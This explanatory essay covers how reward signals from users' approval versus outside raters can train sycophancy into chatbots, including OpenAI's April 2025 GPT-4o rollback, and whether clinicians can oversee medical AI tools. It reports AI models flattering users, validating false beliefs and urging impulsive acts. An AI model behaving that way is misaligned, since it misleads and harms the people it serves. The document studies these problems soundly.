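OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large amount of data, trains it on examples of ideal answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The signals it chooses and the weight it gives each one shape how the finished model behaves.

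People can't score every answer a model writes in training. A common solution, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, is to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and to use its predictions as the reward. Developers now also train on text that AI models generate from written principles, but human feedback is still central. A typical preference model gives each answer a score, *s*, and assumes that

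P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73% of raters should prefer A. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If the raters regularly overlook a fault, the preference model will tend not to lower the score for it.

A user's thumbs-up and a hired rater's comparison contain different information. The user is rating an answer to their own question, so they know what they needed and may already have tried the advice. But they have seen only one of the answers the model could have written, and the developer gets ratings only from users who choose to click. A hired rater typically sees two answers to the same prompt and must say which is better, and the developer can pick which conversations get rated. But the rater has to guess what the person who wrote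 the prompt wanted, and isn't affected by how well the answer works.

OpenAI asks users to compare answers side by side as well as to give thumbs-ups, so the type of rating can vary separately from the type of rater. If a study found that users' thumbs-ups and hired raters' comparisons favoured different answers, the cause could be who was rating or what they were asked to do.

### How much weight can users' approval have?

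Suppose a user describes a quarrel with her sister and asks who was right. One answer agrees with her, and a more candid one points out what she did to make things worse. Users and outsiders score both answers from 0 to 1. All the scores are invented for this example.

| Answer | Users' score | Outsiders' score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Candid | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Let *w* be the weight on users' scores, which leaves 1 − *w* for outsiders' scores. The rewards are

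agreeable: 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.5w

candid: 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.2w

The agreeable answer wins if 0.4 + 0.5w > 0.8 − 0.2w, which is true when the users' weight, w, exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. At a weight of 50%, the candid answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, and at 60%, the agreeable one wins by 0.70 to 0.68. A small change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns, even if nobody changes their mind about either answer.

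The threshold also depends on how strongly each group prefers its favourite. Users prefer the agreeable answer by 0.3 and outsiders prefer the candid one by 0.4, so the threshold is 0.4 / (0.3 + 0.4), or 4/7. If outsiders preferred the candid answer by only 0.1, the threshold would fall to 0.1 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 25%. If they saw no difference between the answers, the agreeable one would win with any weight on users' approval. Giving outsiders more weight therefore helps only if they can see what is wrong with the agreeable answer.

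### People often prefer an AI that agrees with them

Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it flatters people or agrees with them without good reason. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots in random order. The sycophantic one supported the participant's views, another stayed neutral and the third challenged them. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with 33.3% expected by chance.

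People who preferred the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, participants rated a sycophantic chatbot above a neutral one for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but not significantly higher for practical advice or new perspectives. They were probably rating honestly how the conversation felt, so a developer would be wrong to treat their ratings as a measure of how good the advice was.

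To look for slower effects, the same researchers had people discuss personal topics with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. By the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned this measure only as exploratory. However, the sycophantic group consistently found their conversations more helpful, so a developer relying on ratings collected after each conversation would have seen no sign of their lower social satisfaction.

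Training a model on its users' ratings can also harm people who don't get to rate its answers, such as the other person in a user's quarrel. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which participants rated a sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. They were also 28% less willing to repair a conflict with another person when the chat was hypothetical, and 10% less willing when it was live.

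Not everyone likes flattery, and nearly half of the 500 participants chose one of the other two chatbots. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which examines users' discussions of ChatGPT, quotes one user who wrote, "It's really annoying, and I can't trust its evaluation." In about 1.3% of the discussions, users reported that sycophancy had damaged trust. Other users welcomed the validation, and some found it therapeutic. People who discuss a chatbot online may not be typical users, so we can't tell from these discussions how many users notice the problem.

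### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Something similar happens in the invented example when users' weight passes 4/7, although OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals.

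Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's own expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No test required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than a few experts' impressions and launched the update.

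The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. The new model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored usage and user reports, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

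The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it mostly tested whether users approved of a model that OpenAI had just trained to win their approval. If the model had learned to flatter users during training, doing so would also have helped it pass the trial.

The experts were experienced model designers who worked for OpenAI, knew its rules for model behaviour well and spent a lot of time with each new model, so they were not outsiders. The case therefore compares expert judgement with user approval, and offers little evidence on whether outsiders judge better than users. Users also helped to expose the fault, because OpenAI's monitoring after the launch included their feedback. Written complaints can describe problems that don't show up in a count of thumbs-ups.

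This all comes from OpenAI's own early assessment, published a week after the launch. Because the company changed several things at once, its account can't show how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good. It also said it might add a trial phase in which interested users could give direct feedback and explain what is wrong. According to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, OpenAI later replaced GPT-4o with the much less sycophantic GPT-5 despite complaints from users.

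### What users approve of, and what they regret

Ratings of real conversations show a similar problem. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could disempower users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their own value judgements, or leading them to act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government is following them, call their partner toxic, or write a message to an ex that the user sends word for word.

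Anthropic reported that about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to create false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to replace value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". When checked, over 95% of its classifications were within one level of a human rating. This is a loose test, since calling a moderate case severe would count as a success.

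The approval rates come from a different set of conversations. Users rated these 563,612 conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025, and 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-ups. The table compares approval rates for the potentially disempowering conversations with that baseline.

| What the conversation could distort | Approval when the potential was moderate or severe | Approval when the user appeared to have been affected |
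|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above 79.8% | Above 79.8% |
| Value judgements | Above 79.8% | Below 79.8% |
| Actions | Above 79.8% | Below 79.8% |

Users therefore rated potentially disempowering conversations favourably at the time, but poorly when they appeared to have acted on them. The study did not track the same people before and after they acted, so it doesn't establish that people enjoy bad advice until they follow it. The low ratings are also unsurprising, because a case counted as a distorted action only if it included regret that the user linked to the AI's influence. Someone who sent Claude's message and was pleased with the result would not be in this group. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to regret.

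Timing may explain part of the higher approval. The share of thumbs-ups rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to about 83% from June 2025 onwards, and potentially disempowering conversations also became more common after May 2025. The researchers compared the approval rate of these conversations with the average for the whole period, so if most of them came from the later months, timing alone could put their rate up to about three points above that average. Anthropic also points out that people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad.

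Ratings of conversations in which users adopt false beliefs matter most for training. Users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it still rated the conversation favourably. A person who regrets sending a message can tell the developer, but someone who still believes that the government is following them has no reason to click thumbs-down, so waiting longer before asking for a rating might not help.

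Training on human preferences does not have to reproduce this pattern in full. Sharma and colleagues used Claude to generate 360 artificial conversations designed to draw out disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers scored them. The top-scoring answers were disempowering about as often as the average answer, so the model's scores neither strongly encouraged disempowerment nor reliably discouraged it.

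In one of the artificial conversations, a tired person who had a report due and hadn't eaten asked the AI to decide what to do next. The preference model gave a score of 0.84 to an answer that told the person to eat and then work for 45 minutes, and −0.14 to one that gave much the same advice but handed the decision back. Many people would also prefer the first answer, because the person had asked for a decision and the stakes were low. The researchers accept that high ratings could reflect a genuine wish to defer to the AI. An outsider who marked down every answer that made the decision for the user might be imposing their own idea of how independent people should be.

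### What untrained outsiders miss

Outsiders may also miss excessive agreement. For *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reply to nearly 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model replied to each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

The researchers separated three things that a supportive answer can do: soothe the person, reframe the situation by offering another way to see it, or endorse the person's view of what happened and who was to blame. Both the friend and the therapist soothed more than the model did by default. The friend also endorsed more and reframed less. The therapist endorsed less and reframed more, so a model can comfort someone without taking their side.

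Two clinically trained annotators marked these behaviours in 60 replies. Ninety-four untrained American adults rated a larger set that included the same replies, and the researchers took the majority view of about three people per reply. In the table, a hit is a behaviour that the untrained majority marked and both trained annotators had also marked. A false alarm is one that the untrained majority marked but both trained annotators had judged absent.

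| Behaviour | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% | 1.31 |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% | 1.28 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 14% | 1.33 |

The untrained raters caught 18 of the 30 endorsements, or 60%, and correctly left endorsement unmarked in 86% of the cases where it was absent (the specificity). Chi and colleagues conclude that lay people have particular difficulty noticing endorsement. But d′ is almost the same for all three behaviours, which suggests that the raters were about as sensitive to endorsement as to soothing and only needed stronger evidence before marking it. If so, raters told to mark doubtful cases would catch more endorsements but also raise more false alarms.

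With only thirty cases, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained annotators also found endorsement hard to judge. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with each other was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsement. The comparison left out the cases they disagreed on, which were probably the hardest.

Neither the untrained raters nor the annotators had written the posts, so both groups were outsiders, and the study tests the effect of training but not of being in the conversation. Nobody asked the people who wrote the posts what they thought of the replies. They might have found endorsement even harder to notice, because an answer that repeats your own view of a quarrel can seem accurate. They would also have known facts that they left out of the post.

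Overall ratings would have been of little use for training a model to endorse less. The untrained raters gave the friend's replies 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, a difference small enough for the researchers to treat the two as equivalent. If outsiders in the quarrel example likewise gave the agreeable and candid answers almost the same score, even a little weight on users' approval could decide which answer training favored. But less endorsement isn't always better, since someone whose employer has cheated them may need to hear that they are right to be angry.

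AI judges may let developers apply trained judgement to far more answers. For endorsement, two AI models' agreement with the trained annotators' average was 0.63 and 0.65. But Chi and colleagues warn that AI judges may share blind spots with the AI models they assess.

### How well can outsiders judge someone else's conversation?

Outsiders often disagree with one another. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The workers imagined themselves as the person looking for a film and scored each conversation on 18 qualities. Removing careless raters left about five ratings per conversation.

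They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between conversations instead of from raters' habits or chance. For a single rater, it ranged from 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. At least 70% of the variation in one person's scores therefore had nothing to do with which conversation they were reading. Averaging helps. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

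k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A developer who collects only one rating per conversation gets mostly noise. With about five raters, reliability rose to 0.69 for accuracy and satisfaction but only to 0.41 for humanness. Müller and colleagues call reliability above 0.75 good, and by this formula, reaching that level would take seven raters for accuracy and 22 for humanness.

Averaging does not remove errors that the raters share. The researchers also found a strong *halo effect*, in which a general impression influences the scores for separate qualities. Conversations that scored well for satisfaction also tended to score well for trust and for willingness to use the system or buy what it recommended. Scores for accuracy, usefulness and ease of use also rose and fell together. A developer who asks outsiders to rate accuracy may therefore get a second measure of how much they liked the conversation.

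The recommenders in these conversations were people, not AI systems, and the study did not include the participants' views. It therefore doesn't show that users would have been more reliable. Users' ratings may also be subject to a halo effect.

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) compared participants' ratings with those of outsiders. Participants chatted with GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3.1, either about an emotional experience or about a topic such as the piano, and then rated the conversation. For 96 of these conversations, three outsiders each read the text and answered the same questions as if they had been the user.

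Outsiders were poor at guessing what users liked. The correlation between the two groups' preferences was 0.35 for the informational conversations and 0.14 for the emotional ones, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two groups ranked the conversations identically, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.) In one emotional conversation, a user excited about moving out west gave the chatbot 1 out of 5, while the outsiders gave it an average of 3.67.

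The groups also disagreed about whether the chatbot's style resembled the user's. In a conversation about taxes, the user rated the similarity 2 and the outsiders rated it 4.33. The user started out formal while the chatbot was casual, then gradually became more casual. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user remembered having to adapt, whereas the outsiders, who only read the conversation, noticed that the styles ended up alike.

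Some of the gap is noise, because the outsiders' agreement scores with one another were below 0.25 on every question. Even at 0.25, the average of three raters has a reliability of only about 0.5. That average could correlate with users' ratings at no more than about 0.7, even if outsiders did not differ systematically from users.

In the informational conversations, outsiders predicted users' preferences better when they judged something visible in the text. Their ratings of the chatbot's consistency had a correlation of 0.47 with users' preferences, compared with 0.35 for their direct guesses at those preferences. This pattern did not clearly hold in the emotional conversations, where the correlation for consistency was only 0.17. These differences are uncertain because there were so few conversations, but they suggest that developers should ask outsiders what an answer does before asking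 how a user would feel about it.

### Which questions can each group answer?

Neither users nor outsiders are the right source for every rating. Users have an interest in being told they are right, which is a mild form of capture, while outsiders may not know what the user needed. Developers can get more from both groups by asking each about what it is in a position to know.

| Question about an answer | Best placed to judge | Main weakness |
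|---|---|---|
| Did it meet the need behind the question? | The user | May confuse feeling understood with getting good advice |
| Did the advice work? | The user, some time later | Can't report a harm they haven't noticed |
| Is it true? | An outsider with domain knowledge | Needs time and sources to check |
| Does it endorse a one-sided account? | An outsider with relevant training | Hears only the user's side |
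| Could it harm the user or somebody else? | An outsider with relevant training | May not know the user's circumstances |

Users can sometimes also judge whether an answer is true, if they know the subject or get reliable feedback, as a programmer does by running the model's code. A user with neither can only report whether the answer sounded right. An outsider who doesn't know the subject is in much the same position, and also doesn't know why the user asked the question.

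Even if each group answers the right questions, adding up their scores can let enough approval from users offset the outsiders' low score for a false or harmful answer. A developer could instead require every answer to pass the outsiders' check before users' approval counts. In the quarrel example, requiring a score of at least 0.5 from outsiders would rule out the agreeable answer, whatever weight users had. But the rule would work only if the outsiders could see the fault. The untrained raters in Chi and colleagues' study found the friend's replies as helpful as the therapist's, so a minimum score for helpfulness would have let both through.

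## Should clinicians who use a medical AI also monitor it?

Doctors and nurses who use a medical AI might oversee it in two ways, which have different requirements. They might do so in real time, by overruling it for one patient, or systemically, by noticing that it has begun to do worse across many patients.

| What the job needs | Overruling the AI for one patient | Noticing a decline across many |
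|---|---|---|
| Information | The patient's symptoms, history and scans | What the AI said about every patient, and what later proved true |
| Time | Minutes, before treatment starts | Weeks to years |
| Authority | To change a diagnosis or treatment | To change a threshold, restrict the tool or switch it off |

A radiologist can't monitor an AI tool's error rate from her own cases alone, however attentive she is. Suppose a tool for head scans misses 10% of bleeds, and an update raises this to 15%. If she reads 100 scans with a bleed in a year, she should expect 15 misses instead of 10. But even without the update, she would have about a 7% chance of seeing 15 or more, so she couldn't conclude much from one bad year. She also probably won't hear about every miss, as this example assumes. In a hospital with 2,000 scans with a bleed a year, expected misses would rise from 200 to 300, an increase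 that would almost never happen by chance.

### When the AI gives a doctor wrong advice

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists would overrule a mistaken AI. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

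| Radiologists | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced automation bias, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI was wrong. "Experience" here means domain knowledge. None of the radiologists knew the system, because the researchers had made up its suggestions. Some of each drop in the table also comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion, so the wrong advice itself may have reduced accuracy by less than the full drop.

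Experience protected readers more against the AI's errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, compared with 63.3% without the AI. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones, though each group contained only three people. The AI also pointed to a particular spot, which an expert could inspect and dismiss, whereas a suggested rating for a whole mammogram gives the reader less to check.

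Training clinicians in how AI fails does not seem to be enough to ensure that they catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

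If those scores cover all six cases and the doctors did equally well on the three without errors, their reasoning scores on the flawed cases were about 23 points lower. Some doctors may not have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial shows that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice. But it had no group without AI and no group without training, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone or how much the course helped them.

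### Citations can mislead doctors too

A doctor who doubts an AI's answer can check its sources, if it gives any. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether checking sources helps. They built a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and could change their own answer.

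The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the AI helped nearly five times as often as it harmed. The citations strongly affected how they treated its advice. The table covers the questions on which either the doctor or the AI was right at first, but not both. Rejecting a wrong answer from the AI counts as a hit, and rejecting a right one counts as a false alarm.

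| Doctor's view of the citations | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 23.1% (28 of 121) | 0.34 |
| None supports the AI | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 66.0% (33 of 50) | 0.99 |
| All | 64.6% (31 of 48) | 35.7% (61 of 171) | 0.74 |

A citation that seemed to support the AI's answer made doctors much less willing to reject that answer, whether it was right or wrong. This was partly reasonable, because the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question thought a citation supported it, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But relying on citations in this way also led doctors to give up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. With so few cases, the difference in d′ between the first two rows could easily be chance, but the change in the response criterion is too large to dismiss.

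The counts also imply that the AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting all its answers than they did by using their judgement. Randomised trials with language models have found similar results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in one trial. In a second, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

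These results seriously challenge the idea that a doctor's review makes an AI safer. But they come mostly from written cases, in which the AI and the doctor get the same facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that few randomised studies have tested AI during a consultation. In a real clinic, the doctor could learn things the AI doesn't know by examining the patient, asking another question or noticing that the record is wrong. A study that puts everything relevant in the text removes much of that advantage.

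The doctors who gain most from AI may also be the least able to catch its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gains. Inexperienced readers were also the most easily misled in the mammography and aneurysm experiments. A hospital that gives an AI tool to junior doctors because they benefit most should not assume they can also oversee it.

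### Swedish screening found more cancers with AI

Experiments with planted errors measure what happens when an AI is wrong, but a good tool is right most of the time. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured the overall effect of using an AI tool. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted the mammograms by whether one or two radiologists would read them, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

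Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come from a greater readiness to call women back, and d′ rose from 2.81 to 3.03. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening, were slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. That difference could be chance, but the result showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the researchers' 20% margin.

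The trial is strong evidence for letting radiologists use this AI, but weaker evidence that they oversee it well. The gain may come from the AI detecting cancers that radiologists would have missed, rather than from radiologists correcting the AI. Radiologists may still have accepted some of the AI's errors. If a tool gives wrong advice rarely enough, it can leave patients better off even if that advice badly misleads its users.

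### Can doctors lose the skill they need to check?

A doctor can overrule an AI that misses something only if she can find it herself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports signs that regular AI use might weaken this ability. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel, that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without AI. Before their clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations. Afterward, the rate was 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

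One possible reason is that the AI changes how doctors look at the screen. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI's mark may search less widely when working without it.

But the Polish study compared one period with another, and other things may have changed between them. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors had lost no skill. A heavier workload could also have lowered the rate by leaving doctors less time or tiring them. Without a similar group of doctors who never started using AI, these explanations are hard to separate from deskilling. Each doctor did an average of only 76 of these examinations across both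 periods, too few to show reliably whose performance had changed.

A later trial in Norway did not find the same decline. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
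|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, after adjustment for differences between patients. Three of the experienced doctors found polyps less often than before, and three more often.

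The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade after AI is removed. If so, the Norwegian result is little evidence that doctors would keep their skills in a hospital that plans to keep its AI. The Norwegian trial also didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it couldn't have detected a loss that affected only the smallest ones. Even for larger polyps, its margin of error allows for a fall among experienced doctors from 28.3% to about 23%.

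Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after they began using it. Over that time, ordinary practice could have improved the doctors' skills enough to hide a loss from using AI. Deskilling is a reasonable concern, but the evidence so far does not establish that it happens.

If using the AI does erode a doctor's own skill, she becomes a weaker overseer even when she is paying attention. Suppose an AI misses 20 of every 100 polyps, and the doctor can find 70% of those herself. She catches 14, and six go undetected. If her skill falls to 55%, she catches 11, and nine go undetected. Missed polyps would rise by 50% even though the AI had not changed.

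The doctor may not be able to tell that her skill has declined. While the AI is on, it finds most of the polyps she would now miss, so her results can stay good. The Polish researchers could look for a decline only because the doctors still did some examinations without AI. A hospital that uses AI for every patient would have to switch it off for some, or test its doctors on recorded examinations, to learn whether they can still check the AI's work.

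### What the Epic sepsis evaluation found

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018, the electronic health records company Epic Systems released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

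Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%. It also raised alerts for 18% of all patients. These figures imply that about seven in eight alerts were for patients without sepsis, and that the model's d′, a measure of how well it distinguished patients with sepsis from those without, was about 0.5. The model was most likely to help patients whose sepsis it identified and whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time. There were only 183 of them, or 7% of the patients with sepsis.

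A nurse on one ward would have seen some of the false alerts, but she would have found it much harder to notice that the model missed two in three cases, because a missed case produces no alert. Nor could she easily have told how many alerts came too late to matter. The evaluation found these problems in patient records, but it does not prove that users had missed them. Staff were not asked what they had noticed, and some may already have suspected that the model was poor.

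Epic disputed what the results meant, replying that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but made the model miss more cases.

The evaluators were from the University of Michigan rather than Epic, but they were familiar with hospital work, and two were registered nurses. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one evaluator said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients or health systems. Epic had far more data, but the evaluators knew enough about hospital care to ask whether its definition matched the illness doctors treat.

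Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the first model used antibiotics as an input, which may have contributed to its poor performance. Ward staff know that a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. A model that reacts to the order may look accurate when tested on old records without giving the doctor new information.

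### Why outside evaluators need local knowledge

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Each health system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. The model gives scores from 0 to 100, so to compare the sites, the researchers found the cutoff at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

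| Health system | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | False-alarm rate | Alerts that were right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% | 1.21 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 26% | 1.43 |
| Emory | 37 | 6% | 25% | 1.81 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 20% | 2.00 |

The new version of the Epic sepsis model did better than the old one at every site. But an outsider who used Emory's threshold of 37 at Michigan would have caused the model to miss well over 40% of sepsis cases there. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. An evaluator needs to know which patients a hospital treats before applying results from elsewhere.

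Users' impressions can also be misleading. The model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it best at MetroHealth, but only 20% of its alerts there were correct, compared with 26% at Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. Nurses who judged the model by how often its alerts proved useful might have rated it higher at Oregon, even though it was worse at telling patients apart there.

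Outside evaluators can't switch off a hospital's model, and their findings do not always change what hospitals use. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan evaluation, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the original model. It may work acceptably in some of them, since results at the four sites varied widely.

Local knowledge also matters after a tool has passed its tests. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Their risk estimates became less accurate over time, even though nobody had changed the systems. A system might, for example, give patients a 20% risk when 30% of them later fell ill. These errors often appeared before the systems became noticeably worse at ranking patients from low to high risk.

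The decline was more closely linked to changes in how staff worked than to changes in the patients. Missing or late data gave an early warning, while patients' outcomes took longer to reach the records. If a ward starts taking blood samples in the afternoon instead of the morning, a technician who monitors the system may see that results are arriving late but not know why. A nurse may know about the new routine without realising that the AI depends on it. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the new routines caused the errors, but it suggests that neither person would have the whole explanation.

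### Hospital monitoring and its blind spots

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that in 2024, 58.1% of American hospitals using machine learning models evaluated and monitored them after introduction. The share that checked the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that checked them for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. These figures rely on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital could count a single check as an evaluation. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring in radiology still often depends on informal comments from users, occasional audits and reports of harm.

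The American College of Radiology (2026) approved guidance that imaging departments should set up an AI governance group of clinical, technical and compliance leaders. The group should keep a list of every AI tool in use, test each one locally before introducing it, watch for drift, and decide in advance what results would make the department stop using it. Unlike a single radiologist, such a group has results from the whole department and the authority to withdraw a tool.

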